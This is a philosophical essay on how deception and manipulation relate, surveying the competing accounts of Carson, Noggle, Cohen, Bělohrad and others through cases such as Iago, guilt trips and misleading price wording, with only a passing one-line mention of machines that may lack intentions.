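# Is deception a kind of manipulation? The philosophical dispute and AI

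## What do "deception" and "manipulation" mean, and how could they be related?

Deception and manipulation are both ways of influencing people, and both words usually imply criticism. To deceive someone is, roughly, to make them believe something false on purpose. To manipulate someone is to steer their thoughts, feelings or choices by some means other than giving them good reasons or forcing them. Philosophers have written about lying since Augustine, but *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) dates the first papers on the meaning of manipulation to the 1970s. There is still no agreed definition of manipulation, which is partly why philosophers disagree about how it relates to deception. Some think that deceiving a person is one way of manipulating them. Others think that all manipulation works by deceiving, or that the two are different acts that often occur together.

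In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago sets out to destroy his commander, Othello, and drops a handkerchief where it will make him suspect his wife of adultery. Othello comes to believe falsely that she has been unfaithful, which makes him murderously jealous. Iago has both deceived and manipulated him. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle treats Iago as a clear example of a manipulator.

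*Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) gives the example of a guilt trip. A daughter makes a trivial decision about her own life that is none of her mother's business, and her mother asks how she can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing and reluctantly admits that it tends to work on her. Most people would call this manipulation, but it is hard to name anything false that the daughter has come to believe.

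### Deception, lying and keeping quiet

Deception is the easier of the two words to define. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, the philosopher Thomas Carson defines it roughly as "intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), by James Edwin Mahon, gives a fuller version from Carson's 2010 book. On this version, deceiving someone means intentionally giving them a false belief that one does not hold oneself. Someone who passes on an honest mistake therefore deceives nobody, and neither does someone whose story isn't believed, because deceiving, unlike lying, requires the other person to end up with a false belief.

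An older definition is slightly stricter because it applies only when the deceiver believes p is false. Carson's also covers people who have no view either way. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. By Carson's definition, he has deceived her. This report uses Carson's version as the traditional definition from here on.

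Philosophers also disagree about what counts as "causing" a false belief. Mahon thinks a deceiver has to do it through evidence. If a surgeon operates on Ben's brain so that he wakes up believing in English vampires, the surgeon has not deceived him on Mahon's account. Carson counts causes of any kind, including hypnosis and drugs. This disagreement affects where manipulation fits, because the more kinds of cause a definition allows, the more of the unusual ways of giving someone a false belief will count as deception.

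Lying differs from deceiving. On the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be believed, or even be false, to count as a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade has moved there, and the guards find him. The prisoner lied but did not deceive them about where his comrade was.

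People can also deceive without lying. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she also had a date with him last night. Mary has told a misleading truth, which is a true statement chosen so that the hearer forms a false belief. John takes her to mean that she has not seen Valentino. This is a false implicature, something false that a competent hearer infers from a literally true statement. If John believes it, Mary has deceived him just as much as if she had lied.

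Silence is harder to classify because it can leave someone ignorant without giving them a false belief, such as that Riga is the capital of Estonia. Carson holds that withholding information can still be deception where there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it. His example is a tax adviser who knows of an exemption but does not mention it, so the client wrongly concludes that there is nothing more to save. Mahon disagrees in his review of Carson's *Lying and Deception* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He argues that the adviser was wrong to stay silent, but that this does not by itself establish that the adviser *intended* the client to believe something false, as Carson's own definition requires. Mahon seems to be right, because an adviser could fail to mention the exemption out of laziness, without intending to mislead the client.

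### Manipulation, between persuasion and coercion

Manipulation is usually explained by contrast with rational persuasion and coercion. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes rational persuasion as offering someone reasons that they can think about and evaluate, and coercion as narrowing someone's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants. Manipulation lies somewhere between the two. Noggle's encyclopedia entry opens with ten tactics that a man called Irving might try on a woman called Tonya once argument has failed and he is unwilling to use force. These include charming her, nagging her, exaggerating the advantages of his plan, making her feel guilty, threatening to sulk, and getting her to doubt her own judgment.

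It is too broad to count every influence that falls between persuasion and coercion as manipulation. People dress up for job interviews and smile at store clerks. Neither act is an argument or a threat, but it would be odd to call either one manipulation. Philosophers have proposed three main ways to distinguish manipulation from the many innocent influences in this category.

Some accounts start from the idea that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Taken literally, this covers very little. It would include subliminal advertising, if that worked as well as is popularly believed, but none of Irving's tactics, since Tonya keeps deliberating throughout. The more promising version focuses on concealment. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which means intentionally and covertly affecting someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The target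 is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. People who later discover that they were manipulated this way feel like puppets.

Guilt trips and nagging are an obvious difficulty for this account, because they are hard not to notice. Susser and colleagues reply that in such cases the manipulator has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed, so strictly speaking it is only an attempt at manipulation. But the daughter in Cohen's example sees through her mother and gives in anyway, and "attempt" seems the wrong word for influence that worked.

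A second family of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. Deception tricks a person into a faulty belief. Manipulation, on this view, is the attempt to trick a person into any faulty mental state, including a belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention. Noggle has defended the best-known versions. Iago fits the account very well, since he plants false beliefs, baseless suspicions and misplaced rage in Othello. Guilt trips also fit if they induce more guilt than the situation deserves. Defenders disagree about whether the state must be faulty in the manipulator's own eyes or faulty in fact. Peer pressure and emotional blackmail are harder cases because they can work without trickery. A teenager who smokes because his friends will otherwise drop him may have an entirely accurate picture of his friends.

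Those cases all involve pressure, and a third family of accounts builds on it. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing on medical consent in 1986, described a patient who takes a drug he is not persuaded he needs because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. He could say no, but it would be awkward. On this view, persuasion exerts no pressure, coercion exerts a great deal, and manipulation falls in between. Few people offer this as a complete theory, and most who write about pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate.

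Cohen doubts that the scale is even accurate. Suppose a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man offers you a million dollars for them for his own amusement. The offer may well be harder to resist, but people call only the threat coercion.

Defining manipulation as trickery covers some cases that defining it as pressure misses, and vice versa, so some philosophers define it as either trickery or pressure. In the Mistake Account, published in 2025, Noggle tries to identify a single feature underlying both. Cohen has given up on defining manipulation and treats it as a cluster of features that different cases share to different degrees.

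### Four possible relations

Given two kinds of act, one may contain the other, they may be wholly separate, or they may partly overlap. That makes four arrangements, because the containing can go either way. (If it went both ways, the two words would pick out exactly the same acts.)

The first possibility is that all manipulation is deception. Robert Goodin held this view in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980). His test for manipulation is first whether the interference is deceptive, and then whether it goes against the presumed will of the people subject to it. Radim Bělohrad gave the view its most developed defence in 2019. He holds that manipulators always project intentions they don't have, and so always leave the target with at least a false belief about the manipulator.

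Alternatively, every deception may be a manipulation, though some manipulations are not deceptions. This subset view follows from a plain reading of Noggle's trickery account. Susser and colleagues state it outright, calling deception "a special case of manipulation." For example, someone who wants a partner to clean the house can lie and say that the partner's mother is coming to visit. In 2019, Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville argued for the subset view differently, by identifying deception with purposeful, covert manipulation.

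No one appears to defend the view that deception and manipulation are completely separate. As Cohen points out, nobody denies that a great many cases are both, and Iago's treatment of Othello would be enough to refute the view.

On the remaining view, partial overlap, some acts are both deception and manipulation, some are only deception, and some are only manipulation. Cohen holds this view. In 2018 he distinguished the two by whether an influence disturbs how someone's judgment works or merely gives it false information. In his 2023 paper he argued at length against both the claim that all deception is manipulation and the claim that all manipulation is deception. He allows that other philosophers may have assumed partial overlap before him, but says that nobody had properly argued for it.

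Whether deception counts as a kind of manipulation depends largely on how manipulation is defined. If manipulation means inducing faulty mental states, deception almost automatically qualifies, since a false belief is about the plainest example of a faulty mental state. Defining manipulation as hidden influence leads to the same conclusion, because a deception fails once its target sees through it. But if manipulation is defined solely as pressure, most lies fall outside it, since a quiet, well-told lie puts no pressure on anyone. The test cases therefore matter more than the definitions, because they are the only independent way to check whether a definition is right.

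### What the relation does to the ethics

An act is *pro tanto* wrong if it is always wrong to some extent, though other reasons can outweigh the wrong. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving, an interrogator, needs to find it. If manipulation were absolutely wrong, he could not manipulate her even to save the city. If it is pro tanto wrong, he may manipulate her, but he still has a reason to prefer an honest method if one would work equally well. A weaker claim is that manipulation is only *prima facie* wrong, meaning that it is presumed wrong but in some situations is not wrong at all. Bluffing in a game is a plausible example of such a situation.

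If a kind of act is always pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong to some extent, so is any narrower kind within it. For example, if theft is pro tanto wrong, so is shoplifting. Most philosophers regard deception as pro tanto wrong. If they are right and all manipulation is deception, then manipulation is pro tanto wrong too. On the subset view, all deception is manipulation, so judgments about manipulation would apply to deception, including judgments about things other than wrongness. Many medical ethicists hold that manipulation invalidates a patient's consent, and on the subset view it would follow that deception does too.

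On the partial-overlap view, neither inference is valid. Showing that a lie is wrong does not by itself show that a guilt trip is wrong, or vice versa. Cohen concludes that deception and manipulation need separate moral analyses, though each should inform the other, and that it is therefore still an open question whether manipulation is pro tanto wrong.

The inferences also depend on deception or manipulation being generally wrong, and both claims are disputed. Carson, on Mahon's reading, defends a moral presumption only against lying and deception that cause *harm*, while leaving open that more of it may be wrong. If only harmful deception were wrong, telling a stranger on a train the wrong age would not wrong the stranger. Cohen denies in his 2025 book that manipulation is even typically bad, because so much of it merely smooths over social awkwardness. Someone who accepted the claim about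 harm could grant that manipulation is a kind of deception without concluding that manipulation is generally wrong. Similarly, someone who accepted Cohen's claim could grant that deception is a kind of manipulation without concluding that deception is generally wrong.

How deception relates to manipulation can matter for responsibility as well as for wrongness. The philosopher Todd Long holds that people remain morally responsible when they act on false information, but not when someone else has taken over their psychological mechanisms. If Long is right, Cohen suggests, it might be permissible to deceive someone when keeping them responsible matters most, provided that the deception is not also manipulation. The subset view rules out such a case because it counts all deception as manipulation.

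## Can someone be manipulated without being deceived?

Robert Goodin, writing about politics, made deception part of his definition of manipulation. (City Ethics' *Summer Reading* notes that only a few of the cases he catalogued struck him as ethically worrisome.) But defining manipulation this way doesn't show that it requires deception, and anyone who thinks a guilt trip can be manipulation without deception will reject the definition.

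Radim Bělohrad, in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2019), supplied an argument. Cohen reconstructs it in two steps:

1. All manipulators hide their true intentions.
2. Hiding one's intentions gives other people false beliefs about one's state of mind, and that is deception.

If both claims are true, all manipulation is deception, however honest the manipulator is about everything else. An estate agent might tell a buyer only the truth about a house and still mislead him about why she is being so friendly. Bělohrad also concludes that, because manipulation always contains some deception, it is prima facie wrong.

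### Manipulation that the target sees through

Cohen denies that manipulators always hide their intentions. One of his counterexamples is the mother who makes her daughter feel guilty over a trivial decision. Another, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, concerns two parents who have agreed to settle holiday plans between themselves. One wants to go camping and the other does not. During the discussion, the first parent calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the other parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them.

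The reluctant parent has no false beliefs about the trip, the children or the partner's motives, and the trick wouldn't work any better if it were subtler. Nagging is similar. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a teenager who nags for a new phone makes the purpose of the nagging quite obvious. The political theorist Gregory Whitfield has proposed a weaker requirement, that manipulators use methods that let them plausibly deny their intentions. But nagging seems to work, and to count as manipulation, whether or not the teenager could plausibly deny theirs.

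Bělohrad accepts that people sometimes see through a manipulator, but he thinks the real test is whether the manipulator could state the intention openly and still succeed. A mother who announced that she was about to make her daughter feel guilty to get her way would probably fail. Cohen replies that this is the wrong test. The mother's display of hurt moves the daughter, and announcing that one could put on such a display is not the same as putting it on. The announcement fails because it leaves out the display, so its failure is not evidence of whether the daughter had a false belief.

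He adds that some manipulators can be open about what they are doing, and gives the example of open-label placebos, dummy pills that seem to help patients even when doctors tell them what they are taking. This example is less convincing, because a doctor who explains the whole procedure and gets the patient's agreement does not seem to be manipulating anyone.

Bělohrad's other defence is to reclassify the transparent cases as coercion. If people can see what someone is doing to them and still cannot resist, perhaps that person is forcing them. Cohen replies that if open seduction were coercion, adulterers could escape all blame by showing that the other person had openly seduced them, and sex that followed an open seduction would presumptively be rape. He also imagines a wife who seduces her husband to keep him at home. The husband sees what she is doing, enjoys it, and starts pretending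 that he needs to go out. She sees through the pretence and carries on anyway. Each is openly manipulating the other, but it makes little sense to say that they are coercing each other.

Cohen's mildest example is a drug company that sends an attractive sales representative to charm doctors into prescribing its products. The doctors know why the representative has come. Companies keep paying for this charm, so Cohen infers that it works, but nobody would say that the doctors are coerced.

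He needs only one clear case of transparent manipulation that isn't coercive. The camping trip looks like one, since the prospect of disappointed children is unpleasant but falls well short of a threat. Philosophers had noticed such cases long before this exchange, and Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) includes tempting and inciting among them.

Cohen also has an argument that does not depend on the details of Bělohrad's. Nobody can tell a person that they intend to deceive them and then succeed in doing so. Anyone who deceives intentionally must therefore be hiding something. So if some manipulators hide nothing, they are not deceivers, and Goodin's view is false whatever other arguments are made for it.

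### Is hiding an intention enough to deceive?

Many manipulators hide their intentions, but Cohen thinks that some of them still deceive nobody, because keeping quiet about one's motives often just leaves other people ignorant of them. He accepts Carson's conditions for when silence deceives, but he thinks that silence about motives rarely meets them, because people in ordinary conversation aren't generally expected to reveal why they are speaking. If they were, everyone would have a standing obligation to expose their inner life, which would seriously harm privacy and dignity.

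Cohen's test case, Stroke, is about Isaac, who has mostly recovered from a stroke but has a minor disability that makes him feel worthless. His neighbour Nicole is about to go out and buy a shelf she needs when she remembers that Isaac used to take pride in his carpentry and has a soft spot for her. She knocks on his door instead, says that she really needs a new shelf, and begins to say what she remembers about him. Isaac interrupts and offers to come and take measurements. He believes she came for help, but her purpose was to help him. Cohen holds that Nicole manipulated Isaac by playing on his pride and affection but did not deceive him, because she told him truthfully that she needed a shelf.

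Nicole probably did more than keep quiet. Telling a carpenter at his door that you need a shelf conveys that this is why you came, much as Mary's remark about Valentino's mononucleosis conveys that she has not seen him. Nicole's request seems to carry a false implicature. Cohen says that she intentionally gave Isaac a false belief, so on the traditional definition she deceived him. Calling this deception would not oblige anyone to reveal their innermost feelings, since we could say that Nicole deceived Isaac and was right to do so. Stroke is therefore a much weaker case than the camping trip, but Cohen does not need it, because the transparent cases are enough to show that manipulators do not always deceive.

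Without that premise, Bělohrad's moral conclusion also loses its support. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, goes further. He argues that no wrong-making feature, whether deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every manipulation, and concludes that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong. This inference needs a further premise, since every manipulation could be wrong without all of them being wrong for the same reason.

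### Causing a false belief without deceiving

The transparent cases are compatible with the traditional definition of deception because nobody in them tries to cause a false belief. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argued for the more surprising claim that a manipulator can intentionally give someone a false belief without deceiving them.

Cohen thinks philosophers have confused causing a false belief with convincing someone of a falsehood, and that only the latter is deception. Like Mahon, he thinks the surgeon who operates on Ben's brain does not deceive Ben, because the operation bypasses his judgment. But Cohen thinks it is also possible to cause a false belief without deceiving when the target is thinking throughout.

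In Cohen's first example, Pill, a drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because it knows people associate blue with tranquillity. As the company intended, customers come to believe, falsely, that these pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones, which contain the same drug. Cohen argues that the company has deceived no one, because pills have to be some colour and no colour is truthful or untruthful. He contrasts the company with a man in an example of Kant's, who packs his suitcase in plain view so that onlookers will think he is going away. Packing a suitcase conveys "I am about to go on a journey" almost as clearly as the words would. The blue colour works by association and doesn't express the claim that the pills are stronger, so the company has expressed nothing false.

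Scent offers a similar example. Someone selling a house makes it smell of fresh pine because they have read that this works, and buyers overestimate what the house is worth. The seller hasn't concealed any defects or answered any questions falsely, and the buyer can keep the house smelling of pine after the sale.

It does seem more natural to call these tactics manipulation than deception, but one of Cohen's reasons is weak. He says that they could not be legitimate marketing if they were deceptions. People accept some deception as legitimate, such as bluffing at poker, so a tactic can be both legitimate and deceptive.

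Cohen then turns to people who mislead by making true statements. A doctor can tell a patient the whole truth in so much detail that the patient predictably misunderstands it. An advertiser can set accurate information to a cheerful tune, which makes people like the product and then form unfounded beliefs about it. His clearest example is of two neighbouring shops that both sell an item for $100 in cash and $103 by card. One shopkeeper posts a price of $100 and a surcharge for cards. The other posts $103 and a discount for cash, expecting, correctly, that most people will conclude that his shop is cheaper. Cohen argues that the second shopkeeper has not convinced anyone of a falsehood. He has given the same information as his neighbour, whom nobody would accuse of deception. And if 95% of customers pay by card, it is also more natural to post the card price.

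Cohen thinks the false beliefs in these cases arise in the same way. He distinguishes the *content* of judgment, the information that goes into it, from its *form*, the way it processes that information. Someone who believes a plausible lie may be reasoning well from false information, whereas the shoppers reasoned badly from true information, as the shopkeeper knew they would. On Cohen's view, deceivers corrupt the content of judgment, while manipulators who mislead without deceiving interfere with its form, for instance by distracting people, overloading them or triggering a bias.

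Cohen argues that telling someone a falsehood that they end up believing is not always deception. In one kind of case, A tells B something false and wildly implausible, such as that the chairman is about to resign and join a circus. B does not take A's word for it, but he thinks A is too cautious to risk saying such a thing unless it were true, and on reflection this outweighs the implausibility. B ends up believing the claim, just as A had planned. Cohen concludes that A manipulated B but did not deceive him, because B was persuaded by his own misjudgment of A's boldness and not by A's assertion.

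So he concludes that a deceiver must communicate a falsehood, and that the falsehood must directly cause the false belief, meaning that the hearer takes it to justify the belief. Falsehoods include false implicatures and gestures like packing a suitcase. Mary still deceives John about Valentino, even though what she says is literally true. The shopkeeper with the cash discount does not deceive anyone.

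An example in Cohen's 2025 book fits these conditions well. You ask whether Nicky is at home, and I reply that she is not home on Wednesdays. This is true, but today is not Wednesday, and I know you think it is. My reply conveys that Nicky is out, so I have deceived you. Cohen also calls it manipulation, because I have exploited your mistake about the day.

Cohen allows one exception, for falsehoods told to avoid misleading people. Someone who has survived an absurdly improbable series of events may have to change a few details because nobody would believe the exact truth. If the listeners care about the overall story and not the details, Cohen thinks changing them is not deception, even though it directly convinces the listeners of falsehoods.

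### Can the two mechanisms be separated?

It is hard to accept that the circus story involves no deception. A told B something false, intending him to believe it, and B did. It also isn't clear that B reasoned badly. Judging a claim by how much the speaker stands to lose is often sensible, and A's reputation for caution was misleading evidence. If so, B's judgment worked properly on misleading information, and under the distinction between form and content this should count as deception.

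Krstić and Saville (2019) raised a general objection of this kind in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*. They argued that some manipulators use their victim's reasoning without interfering with it, and that a person can deceive someone under uncertainty without adding a false premise to that person's reasoning. Either possibility would mean that the distinction between form and content does not exactly match the distinction between manipulation and deception.

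In a 2024 article that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites as a critique of Cohen, Vladimir Krstić rejects an argument that philosophers have used against the traditional definition of deception. According to that argument, compromising someone's reasoning is manipulation and not deception, while exposing them to misleading evidence is deception and not manipulation. Krstić defends the traditional definition, which he thinks fits our most basic intuitions. If that definition is right, the drug company deceives its customers after all.

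Iago illustrates why the split is difficult to maintain. He uses the handkerchief as misleading evidence and also inflames Othello's jealousy until Othello can no longer weigh evidence properly, and both lead to the same false belief. Cohen can still call this deception if Iago has communicated a falsehood that Othello takes to justify his belief. But then compromised reasoning cannot by itself show that an act is *not* deception, because that has to depend on whether someone communicated a falsehood.

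In *Deceiving versus manipulating*, Fallis (2024) agrees with Cohen that people can intentionally cause false beliefs by manipulation without deceiving, and thinks this is even more common than Cohen suggests, especially in the digital world. But he argues that Cohen's definition excludes clear cases of deception, and proposes defining deception in terms of evidence instead.

The handkerchief case helps explain why this approach is appealing. A planted handkerchief is misleading evidence of adultery, and planting it is clearly deception. Yet leaving a handkerchief somewhere is not a statement and, unlike packing a suitcase, has no conventional meaning. Cohen could stretch "communicating a falsehood" to cover planted evidence, but that would bring his definition very close to an evidence-based one. Such a definition also gives a simple reason to exclude Pill, since the colour of a pill is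 not evidence of its strength. The cash discount is harder to classify because a discount often is some evidence of a low price.

### Is misleading with the truth only a failure to help?

Cohen cares where the boundary between deception and manipulation lies because he thinks deception is normally worse. He argues that not communicating falsehoods is a negative duty, meaning a duty to refrain from doing something. Making sure that other people judge soundly what one tells them is at most a positive duty, a duty to do something, and he holds that positive duties are either less strict than negative ones or not duties at all.

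Cohen knows that philosophers have misused this kind of argument. On one reading of Augustine and Kant, only liars breach a negative duty, and a speaker who misleads by false implicature has merely failed to help the hearer avoid a mistake. Cohen rejects this view, because the rules of implicature are as much a part of language as literal meaning.

His own position is open to a similar objection. The shopkeeper who advertises a cash discount chooses his wording *because* customers will misread it, so he does more than stand by while they make a mistake. To avoid this, he only has to refrain from choosing words for that purpose, which is a negative duty. A positive duty would be something like checking the arithmetic with each customer.

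Cohen points out that influences of this kind are unavoidable. A pill must have some colour, size and brand name, and a disclosure of all their psychological effects would be comically long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers a similar defence of "nudges", subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, with an example. Jones is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he cannot help bumping into people, and he takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse Jones. Similarly, every price must be worded somehow, but that does not excuse wording it to mislead.

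Cohen's better argument is that much everyday manipulation only smooths over awkwardness. Someone who never smiled to ease an encounter, or never waited for a good moment to ask a favour, would be hard to live with. This is a good reason to doubt that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, but it helps less in defending the shopkeeper. Waiting for a good moment need not give anyone a false belief. A forced smile might, but a smile conventionally conveys that one is pleased, so a forced one may well count as a small deception on Cohen's own conditions.

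People can also wrong their listeners without communicating anything false. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2023) considers persuaders who sincerely believe their conclusion but deliberately hide accurate evidence from the person they are trying to convince. It argues that these persuaders disrespect that person's consent and autonomy, although in many contexts withholding evidence is not manipulation.

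Fallis denies that deception is morally worse than other forms of manipulation. He argues that if Cohen were right, much of what happens on the internet would be morally better than old-fashioned deception. An online shop might stop lying about its prices and make the same sales with accurate wording that it knows customers will misread. The customers would end up with the same false belief and lose the same money, and the shop's owners would have intended both. Cohen could reply that accurate information at least gives customers a chance to catch the mistake. This is a real difference, but a small one if the owners chose the wording because hardly anyone would notice.

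## Is every deception a manipulation?

The guilt trip and the camping trip show that people can manipulate without deceiving, but leave open whether people can deceive without manipulating. Robert Noggle's theory of manipulation implies that they cannot. As far as Cohen knew, nobody had tried to refute it directly until 2023.

### Leading people astray

Noggle first set out the theory in *Manipulative Actions*, which opens with eight cases that seem to have little in common. A swindler poses as a police officer and asks his victim to withdraw her life savings to help him catch a dishonest bank teller. Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. A man sulks until his friend gives in. The psychologist B. F. Skinner's students reportedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. Noggle wanted to know what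 makes all of these cases manipulation, given that only some involve deception.

He answers that manipulators try to lead people astray. He thinks there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of these ideals.

A belief should be true, and people should attend to it only when it is relevant to the situation. A desire should match what the person believes they have most reason to do. If Christ believes he should keep fasting, making him want bread more than he wants to fast gives him a desire that fails this standard. An emotion should be appropriate to the facts and draw attention to what matters. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing restaurants. Hansel chose last time, but he sulks so that Gretel's sympathy will make his wishes seem more important than they are.

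People often disagree about which emotions are appropriate and which facts are relevant, so the theory has to specify whose standards count, and Noggle chose the influencer's. On his account, a racist who sincerely believes that racial fear is warranted does not manipulate people by stirring it up, although he is guilty of racism. Noggle gave two reasons. First, it makes little sense to prohibit manipulation unless people can tell when they are doing it, and the only standards they can be sure of are their own. Second, using the influencer's standards keeps manipulation parallel to lying, because whether someone lies depends on what they believe and not on the facts. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* credits the definition with avoiding difficult debates about autonomy, freedom and practical rationality.

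The subset view follows from the ideal that beliefs should be true. A deceiver tries to give someone a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, and so manipulates that person by trying to make them fall short of this ideal by the deceiver's own standards. Noggle drew this conclusion and applied it to misleading truths as well as lies. For example, a charity misleads donors with the truth if it advertises its good cause but doesn't mention that most donations go on overheads, including large salaries.

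The derivation has a small gap. When Michael convinced Gertrude that the bridge was safe, he had no idea whether it was. On the traditional definition he deceived her, but he did not try to give her a belief that he thought was false. To count Michael as a manipulator, Noggle needs another ideal, such as basing beliefs on good evidence, but few people would object to adding one.

Noggle did not conclude that all manipulation is wrong for the same reason as lying. He considered the legal philosopher Charles Fried's idea that people who assert something implicitly promise that they believe it. Noggle doubted that people could have a similar agreement not to manipulate each other, because it would usually be too hard to tell when someone had broken it. He thought that friends and loved ones, unlike strangers, do implicitly agree not to manipulate each other. So even if deception is a kind of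 manipulation, lying to a stranger may be wrong in a way that tempting a stranger is not.

### Adding pressure to the theory

In a 2020 passage that Cohen quotes, Noggle wrote that trickery accounts generally make deception a special case of manipulation. By then he thought these accounts were incomplete, because nagging and emotional blackmail can manipulate people without tricking them. He proposed that pressure is manipulative when it works by getting people to act *akratically*, or against their own better judgment. For example, a parent might decide against a new phone for a teenager, then buy one to stop the nagging while still thinking it a bad idea. Acting akratically is a mistake, and so is adopting a faulty belief or emotion. Noggle's 2025 Mistake Account therefore defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake.

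Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure works through akrasia. Noggle cites the criticism in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry and says it remains to be seen whether the claim will prove convincing. The camping trip illustrates the problem. The reluctant parent is right that going has become the better option and acts on that judgment, so it is hard to identify a mistake. Noggle could deny that the parent was manipulated, but the case looks like the kind of pressure he extended the theory to cover.

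Even if Cohen is right about akrasia, the Mistake Account still counts every deception as a manipulation, because a false belief is a faulty mental state whether or not pressure works the way Noggle thinks.

### Deception as covert manipulation

Krstić and Saville reached the subset view without relying on ideals. They argued that deceiving a person under uncertainty always involves manipulating that person's response. They concluded that "purposeful covert manipulations constitute deception" (quoted in Cohen), but that overt ones do not. On their view, a company that secretly exploits people's associations with blue pills is deceiving its customers, while an obvious guilt trip is only manipulation.

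This seems to count too many things as deception. Skinner's students manipulated him purposefully and covertly, but on Noggle's reading of the story they gave him an urge to move towards the door without convincing him of anything. They don't seem to have deceived him, unless he also formed a false belief about why they were paying attention.

The subset view, though, requires only the converse claim, that every deception is a covert manipulation. Intentional deceivers do have to hide what they are doing, but it is a further question whether covertly giving someone a false belief always counts as manipulating them. Cohen's 2023 paper offers three counterexamples to the subset view.

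### Deceiving by accident and lying for fun

Some philosophers, including Jonathan Adler, hold that people can deceive unintentionally, but manipulation seems to require an intention to influence someone. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a passive-aggressive person who makes others feel guilty without admitting to herself that she is doing so, and Cohen thinks even this person intends to influence them. If deception can be unintentional and manipulation cannot, then some deceptions are not manipulations.

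This argument has no force for anyone who accepts the traditional definition of deception, which requires intention. Cohen himself sided with the "vast majority" of philosophers in 2018 in accepting that requirement, and in 2023 he sets the minority view aside after stating the argument. If "deceive" can be used loosely, as when people say that appearances deceived them, it is not clear why "manipulate" has to be used strictly. The issue is harder to set aside for machines, which may have no intentions.

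In Liar, Cohen's next case, Larry makes up beautiful false stories whenever people ask him questions. He knows the stories are believable, and his listeners don't suspect him. He tells the stories purely for the pleasure of inventing them and doesn't care how they affect anyone. Cohen argues that Larry deceives his listeners, because he knowingly tells them falsehoods in situations that call for the truth, but doesn't manipulate them, because he doesn't intend to influence them.

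On the traditional definitions of deceiving and lying, Larry does neither, because he does not intend anyone to believe him. Liar also fits badly with the short definition of deception that Cohen preferred in 2018, "the intentional act of convincing another of a falsehood", because Larry is not trying to convince anyone of anything.

The case also conflicts with another argument in the 2023 paper. Cohen describes Paul, who manipulates Mary into liking him and unintentionally gives her some false beliefs. Cohen says Paul has not deceived Mary, because Paul did not intend her to have those beliefs. But Larry does not intend his listeners to have false beliefs either. Cohen could answer that knowingly stating falsehoods is a separate way to deceive that does not require this intention. A defender of the subset view could reject this addition to the definition.

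One might instead say that Larry intends the false beliefs in a weak sense, because he knows he is causing them. But in that sense he also intends to influence people. Cohen replies that almost everything people do involves other people indirectly, so an intention this weak is not enough for manipulation. He may be right, but then it is hard to see why it should be enough for deception.

### The pedestrian who says "No clue!"

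Cohen's third case, Grumpy, is a much stronger counterexample because it also counts as deception under the traditional definition. Smith wakes up in a bad mood and does not want to talk to anybody. At a traffic light, a passerby asks him whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer, but he expects that answering might lead to another question, so he says "No clue!" and the passerby moves on. Smith has lied, and the passerby now falsely believes that Smith doesn't know. Cohen suspects that people will not think of this as manipulation unless they already accept a theory on which all deception is manipulation.

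Manipulation has no agreed definition, so Cohen looks at what it is typically like. People talk about manipulators pushing buttons, pulling levers and controlling puppets. He takes this to mean that manipulators "play with" their targets. On his view, a manipulator pays attention to how a particular person's mind works, uses this to steer that person, and gives them a role in some scheme.

Smith does none of this. His lie works the way a true answer would, simply because the passerby understands the words, and he needs no insight into the passerby's mind. Cohen connects this to his distinction between form and content, since Smith supplies false information without interfering with how the passerby reasons. Cohen also compares a crude lie to forcibly turning someone's head so that they can't see something, which would make it more like coercion than manipulation.

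Smith isn't quite as inattentive as Cohen suggests. He predicts what the passerby might do after a helpful answer and chooses a reply that will prevent it, which is a minor form of psychological steering. Cohen says that brushing someone off is only Smith's goal, and that what matters is how he achieves it. But predicting the passerby's reaction is part of how he achieves it.

It is also unclear how much it matters that the word "manipulation" does not come to mind. People tend to use the most specific word that fits, so someone who sees a dog does not usually think "mammal". However, almost everyone would agree if asked that a dog is a mammal, whereas many would probably hesitate to agree that Smith manipulated the passerby. Noggle's theory gives no reason to hesitate, because Smith tried to give the passerby a belief that Smith knew was false.

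The Grumpy case therefore refutes the subset view only if manipulation requires steering people through their psychology. Someone who defines manipulation as inducing faulty mental states can accept that Smith's lie is a very crude manipulation. Cohen grants that the case is not "a decisive proof" and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. This is reasonable, because Smith's lie looks so unlike what Iago does to Othello that anyone who calls both manipulation ought to explain why.

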